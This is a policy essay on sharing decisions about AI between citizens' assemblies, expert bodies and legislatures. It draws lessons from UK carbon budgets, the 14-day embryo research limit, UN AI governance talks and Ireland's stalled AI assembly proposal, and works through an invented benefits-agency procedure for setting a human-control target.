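One way for two bodies to share a decision is a draft that lapses unless an assembly confirms it. In two older UK arrangements, experts propose a number and Parliament decides on it. One sets carbon budgets, and the other sets the 14-day limit on growing human embryos for research. Both are indirect evidence because neither concerns AI, but they show how a shared target holds up over many years. Nobody has yet tried most of the similar proposals for AI.

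### Carbon budgets: experts advise, Parliament votes

The Climate Change Act 2008 sets a target for the UK's greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 and requires a cap, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period until then. The Climate Change Committee, an expert body appointed by ministers, recommends the level of each budget. Ministers then propose a level and Parliament votes on it. If the proposed level differs from the committee's, ministers must publish their reasons.

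In practice the committee has chosen most of the numbers. Ministers had planned to cut emissions by 60% from 1990 levels by 2050. In October 2008 the committee recommended 80%, ministers accepted within days, and the House of Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3. In 2019 the committee recommended net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas as the country still emits. The Commons approved this after about 90 minutes of debate, without a formal vote. Legislators can accept or reject the order that sets a carbon budget but can't amend it, so they never choose between several levels.

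The six budgets that ministers set between 2009 and 2021 all followed the committee's advice, and the UK met the first three, with some help from a recession and the pandemic. Ministers have found it harder to plan for the later ones. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting them were unlawful. Campaigners could bring those cases because the Act gives the duty to a particular minister.

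The Act gave ministers until 30 June 2026 to set the seventh budget, which covers 2038 to 2042. The committee recommended 535 million tonnes, which would put emissions 87% below 1990 levels by 2040. The main parties no longer all support the arrangement. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. Having to publish reasons can embarrass a minister who wants a weaker budget, but it can't stop a new majority from abolishing the system.

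### The 14-day limit: a number that cost little at first

The limit on embryo research came from a committee of 16 people, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. At about 15 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears in an embryo, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins. A majority of the committee took the streak's appearance as the start of an individual's development and proposed a limit of 14 days. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested a different biological marker, the beginning of the nervous system at 17 days. Three of the committee's members opposed all research on embryos.

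Parliament took six years to agree. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won its first main vote by 238 to 66 but ran out of time. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days. The law also created a role for a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses each project. So the Warnock committee chose the 14-day limit, Parliament chose between that limit and a ban, and the regulator applies the limit.

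The limit has lasted 36 years and many other countries have copied it, partly because compliance is easy to check by counting days. But for the first 25 years no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long, so the limit stopped hardly any research. In 2016, two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then ended their experiments because of it. A human-control target would not have such an easy start, because software can already do much of the work it would reserve for people.

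In November 2024, the regulator recommended extending the limit to 28 days. In an earlier public dialogue, about 70 people had discussed embryo research with scientists, and many were open to a longer limit under strict rules. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, is now reviewing the limit, and its work includes a public dialogue. Only Parliament can change the limit. Scientists can also now build models of embryos from stem cells, and the 1990 law doesn't cover these models. A review of a human-control target would likewise have to check whether the target still covers the right decisions and whether its level is right.

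Unlike the Climate Change Act, the embryo law set no date for reviewing its limit. Scientists reopened the question when the limit began to restrict their research, and the public joined in later.

### Which AI tasks suit an assembly?

In AI policy, an assembly could state what people value and how much risk they will accept, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether officials acted properly. None of these tasks requires a quick answer or much technical skill. An assembly should not try to diagnose why a system failed, because diagnosis takes specialists and may have to happen within hours. Sharing the technical details with 100 people could also reveal a weakness that someone might exploit.

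Suppose a software update at the invented benefits agency wrongly refuses 3,000 claims in a week. Engineers and the regulator find the fault. An assembly has already decided that officials may switch the software off and make provisional payments for up to four weeks, but may not lower the review target to clear the backlog, so officials can act on the first day without waiting for a vote. Months later, a new group of residents chosen by lot examines whether the officials stayed within those limits.

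Limits set in advance won't fit every emergency. Vague limits restrain nobody, and officials may break very strict ones for good reasons. A legislature could let officials exceed the limits for a few days if they report it immediately and explain why.

The members' work also can't be fully separated from expert work, because they can't judge whether officials acted reasonably until somebody tells them what the officials could have known at the time. The agency's own engineers would have an interest in that answer, so the review needs experts who had no part in the incident.

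### A witness for an agreed pace

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's first digital minister, propose using a global citizens' assembly to help companies and governments slow AI development together. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company's systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang doubt that this is enough, because each company fears that its rivals won't slow down, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

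They compare the problem to a stag hunt, a situation from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and would leave only out of fear that another hunter will.

An invented example shows how much trust this takes. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each company, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth 0. If p is the chance that all its rivals slow down, a company gains by joining them only when 4p > 3, or p is above 75%. With four rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep its word, p is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the company races. If better information raised its trust in each rival to 95%, p would be about 81% and it would slow down.

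Landemore and Tang argue that this kind of trust needs both verification and a witness that all sides believe. The evaluators can provide some of the verification, but companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they judge against, so a rival or a foreign government has little reason to rely on their verdict. An assembly that represented the world's population and was independent of companies and governments would be a more credible witness.

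The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while everyone else slowed down were worth 5 to a company instead of 3, the company would race no matter how much it trusted the others, and a witness could only report that it had raced. Landemore and Tang argue that a temporary lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown, but a government that expects a decisive military advantage from AI may disagree.

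Members of an assembly can't inspect an AI system themselves. They would be credible witnesses only if the evaluators answered to them, so the assembly should at least choose the thresholds and approve the evaluators. A human-control target differs from an agreed pace, but the work could be divided in the same way, with citizens choosing the level and independent specialists measuring whether anyone has breached it.

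Landemore's earlier plan for a three-tier consultation also gives governments a role, arguing that only public authorities can give an assembly official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the result. The United Nations would convene the final global assembly and guarantee that the companies didn't end up owning the process they had started.

### A place in UN talks

Experts already have a formal place in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session ended in Geneva on 7 July 2026. A scientific panel of 40 people presented a report it had written in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). A campaign called the Citizens' Track wants a comparable place for the public.

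People from four institutions, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, and the non-profit Connected by Data, wrote the campaign's white paper, which came out on 6 July. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a summary by Davies, asks the people who run AI talks to create "docking points", where they would have to hear and consider the results of public deliberation. The campaign's submission to the UN, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), is more specific and suggests that a global civic assembly could contribute to the agenda before each meeting and have speaking time at it. Affected communities would help check whether governments had kept their commitments, and someone would track what happened to the public's suggestions and report back.

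The campaign has plenty of material for such meetings. *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (University of Sheffield, 2026) describes a casebook of over 80 public exercises on AI from the past five years, with more than 200,000 participants from over 95 countries. In one British project in 2025, over 1,000 school students discussed generative AI in education within six weeks. Davies reports that this led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. Davies has an interest in the claim, since his organisation lists the project among its own work, but it is still a rare link between a public discussion and a rule.

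In July the campaign had an official side event and an exhibition stand in Geneva, but no permanent place in the talks. Citizens' Track on AI lists recommendations published on 31 July for the next Global Dialogue. It also lists workshops in September to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

A docking point is useful because good recommendations often get lost between bodies. But giving an assembly speaking time only obliges delegates to listen. British ministers must give reasons if they reject the emissions limit that the Climate Change Committee recommends, and the UN could ask governments to do the same when they reject an assembly's proposals. This obligation would still be weak, because the UN has no voters who could punish a government for a poor answer.

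### Ireland: a recommendation without a reply

Ireland has more experience of national citizens' assemblies than almost any other country, and its parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence has twice asked for one on AI. The committee first did so in a report in December 2025. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025) summarises the report's 85 recommendations. The committee repeated the request on 9 June 2026. The same day, its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, urged the government to set up the assembly, in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fine Gael is his party and is part of the government.

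The government has responded to worries about AI but has not answered this request. A week after the second report, the prime minister, Micheál Martin, answered 20 questions on the national AI strategy together. Dáil Éireann's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) record his proposal for a forum where government, unions and employers would discuss AI's effects on work. Neither Martin nor any member who spoke mentioned a citizens' assembly.

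Martin announced the forum in October, The Irish Times reported in *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). The day before, the newspaper's *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026) had described plans for a committee of ministers that he would chair. Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly in November, according to the newspaper's *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026). As of early December 2026, the government is not known to have accepted or rejected the idea.

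Neither new body would do the job of a citizens' assembly. Unions and employers can speak for people with jobs, but patients and people who have been refused benefits would have no seat at the forum. The cabinet committee is made up of politicians who already make the decisions.

A committee can't create an assembly by itself, because that takes a resolution of both houses of parliament. Even a government's promise may not be enough. The previous government promised four assemblies, including one on education, but in January 2024 a member was still asking when parliament would get a resolution on its terms of reference (Dáil Éireann, 2024).

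If the Irish assembly goes ahead, it will need a narrower mandate. The committee wants it to cover AI, "digitalisation" and technology in general, and a question that broad would probably produce principles rather than a target. To recommend a target for human control, members would need to spend at least a weekend on one kind of decision and have several costed levels of control to choose from.

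### One procedure for the benefits agency

A combined procedure would give each of the four decisions to a particular body and specify what that body must hand over. No government has tried the version below, and its details are invented.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | What the proposer hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Assembly | Legislature | A purpose statement: which decisions need a person, and why |
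| Measure | Regulator | Legislature, after the assembly has checked it | A definition of "re-decided" and an options sheet |
| Level | Assembly | Legislature | A recommended share, with all the vote counts |
| Breach and review | Regulator | Legislature | Draft penalties and triggers, then regular audits |

The legislature starts by writing the mandate. It asks how much of the decision humans should make when the agency refuses a benefit, promises to vote on the answer within 90 days, and sets the median as the counting rule.

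The assembly then meets for two weekends to discuss coverage and purpose. Suppose members decide that the target should apply to refusals but not awards, and that officials should reach their own view instead of confirming the software's. They write this down as the purpose statement and pass it to the regulator, which is the first handover.

The regulator has eight weeks to turn the statement into something an auditor can count. It adopts the definition of "re-decided" from the original example. It also prepares the options sheet, using that example's error rates:

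| Share re-decided | Full-time staff | Wrong refusals corrected each year | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 200 | 4,800 |
| 20% | 6 | 800 | 4,200 |
| 50% | 15 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 100% | 30 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

At the second handover, the assembly meets again and checks whether the definition fits its purpose. If the regulator had let officials see the software's answer first, members could send the definition back. The assembly then votes on the level. If the 100 members split as in the earlier voting example, the median is 20%.

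The third handover is to the legislature. Suppose the minister would prefer 5%, which would save between four and five posts. The minister must still put 20% to a vote first and publish reasons for proposing anything else. The bill contains the level, the definition and the money for six officials, so legislators can't approve the target without funding it. Once the bill passes, the regulator enforces the target and an outside auditor reports every quarter. If the auditor's figures meet a review trigger, the process starts again.

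The process need not always start from the beginning. The assembly could vote in advance on a second level, for use if the software's error rate fell below 1%. The regulator could then ask legislators to adopt that level without reconvening the assembly. Without that vote, somebody would have to decide whether a change was purely technical or called for asking people again, and the regulator would have a good deal of influence over that decision.

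### Where the design could fail

Politicians could accept only the parts they like of a four-part target, as the French government did with its climate convention's 149 proposals. A minister could announce that the government had accepted the 20% in full, then drop the requirement that officials decide before seeing the software's answer. By the earlier estimate, officials would then correct 200 mistakes a year instead of 800.

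A single vote on the level and the definition together would make this harder and increase the risk that legislators who dislike one part reject both. Legislators should therefore be able to propose amendments, with published reasons. *Citizens' Assembly on Education* (Ó Cathasaigh) records a member of the Irish parliament asking how to stop assembly reports from being "idly left on a shelf". A deadline for the vote addresses that worry better than a general promise to consider the results.

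When several bodies share a decision, each can blame another for a failure. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Suppose officials re-decide only 14% of refusals one year. The agency says the legislature gave it too little money, legislators say the regulator's definition takes too long to apply, and the regulator says the assembly asked for that definition. All three could be partly right, and claimants would still have nobody to hold responsible.

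The British climate cases suggest fixing this by giving one office-holder a legal duty to meet the target. In this example, the agency's head would have to keep the share at 20% or stop automatic refusals, even if someone else caused the shortfall. This is fair only if the head can publicly tell the legislature that the money is insufficient, and legislators must then provide more or openly lower the target.

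Experts can also narrow the choice before anyone votes, as Irish doctors did when they drafted the 12- and 22-week limits. If the regulator left 20% off the options sheet and offered only 0%, 5%, 50% and 100%, most of the 20 members who wanted 20% would choose 5%, the closest option. If all 20 did, they would form a majority with the 45 who had already chosen 0% or 5%, and the median would fall from 20% to 5% even though no one's views had changed.

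The regulator might have an innocent reason, such as keeping the sheet short. Members should therefore be able to add a level and have it costed before they vote. Claimants' groups and the software company should also see the draft sheet and publish their objections. The experts' error rates and staffing estimates would still influence the votes, but that influence would be easier to notice.

Cost is the most practical objection. Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025) reports what the Irish prime minister's department spent on its assemblies. The one on drugs cost about €1.64 million, and the one on gender equality about €1.5 million. The assembly of 2016 to 2018 cost €2.05 million but dealt with five subjects, including abortion, at an average of about €410,000 each.

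If a reviewing official costs €60,000 a year, the agency's six officials cost €360,000. An assembly as expensive as the one on drugs would cost as much as about four and a half years of their work. That is hard to justify for one agency, but if one assembly set a level for a type of decision that 20 agencies make, such as refusing somebody an income, the cost would be about €82,000 per agency. The assembly's members would have less time to learn how each agency works, so the regulator would have to point out any agency for which the common level made no sense.

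Governments could save more by using assemblies that already exist. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several designs for global deliberation, including one with an expert group that has a budget for commissioning public discussions on AI. The group might, for example, pay a standing assembly on climate change to consider AI's environmental effects. This would avoid recruiting new members every time, but the experts would decide which questions citizens answered. A legislature could limit that power by letting the assembly's members choose some of the questions, as the citizens' council in East Belgium does.
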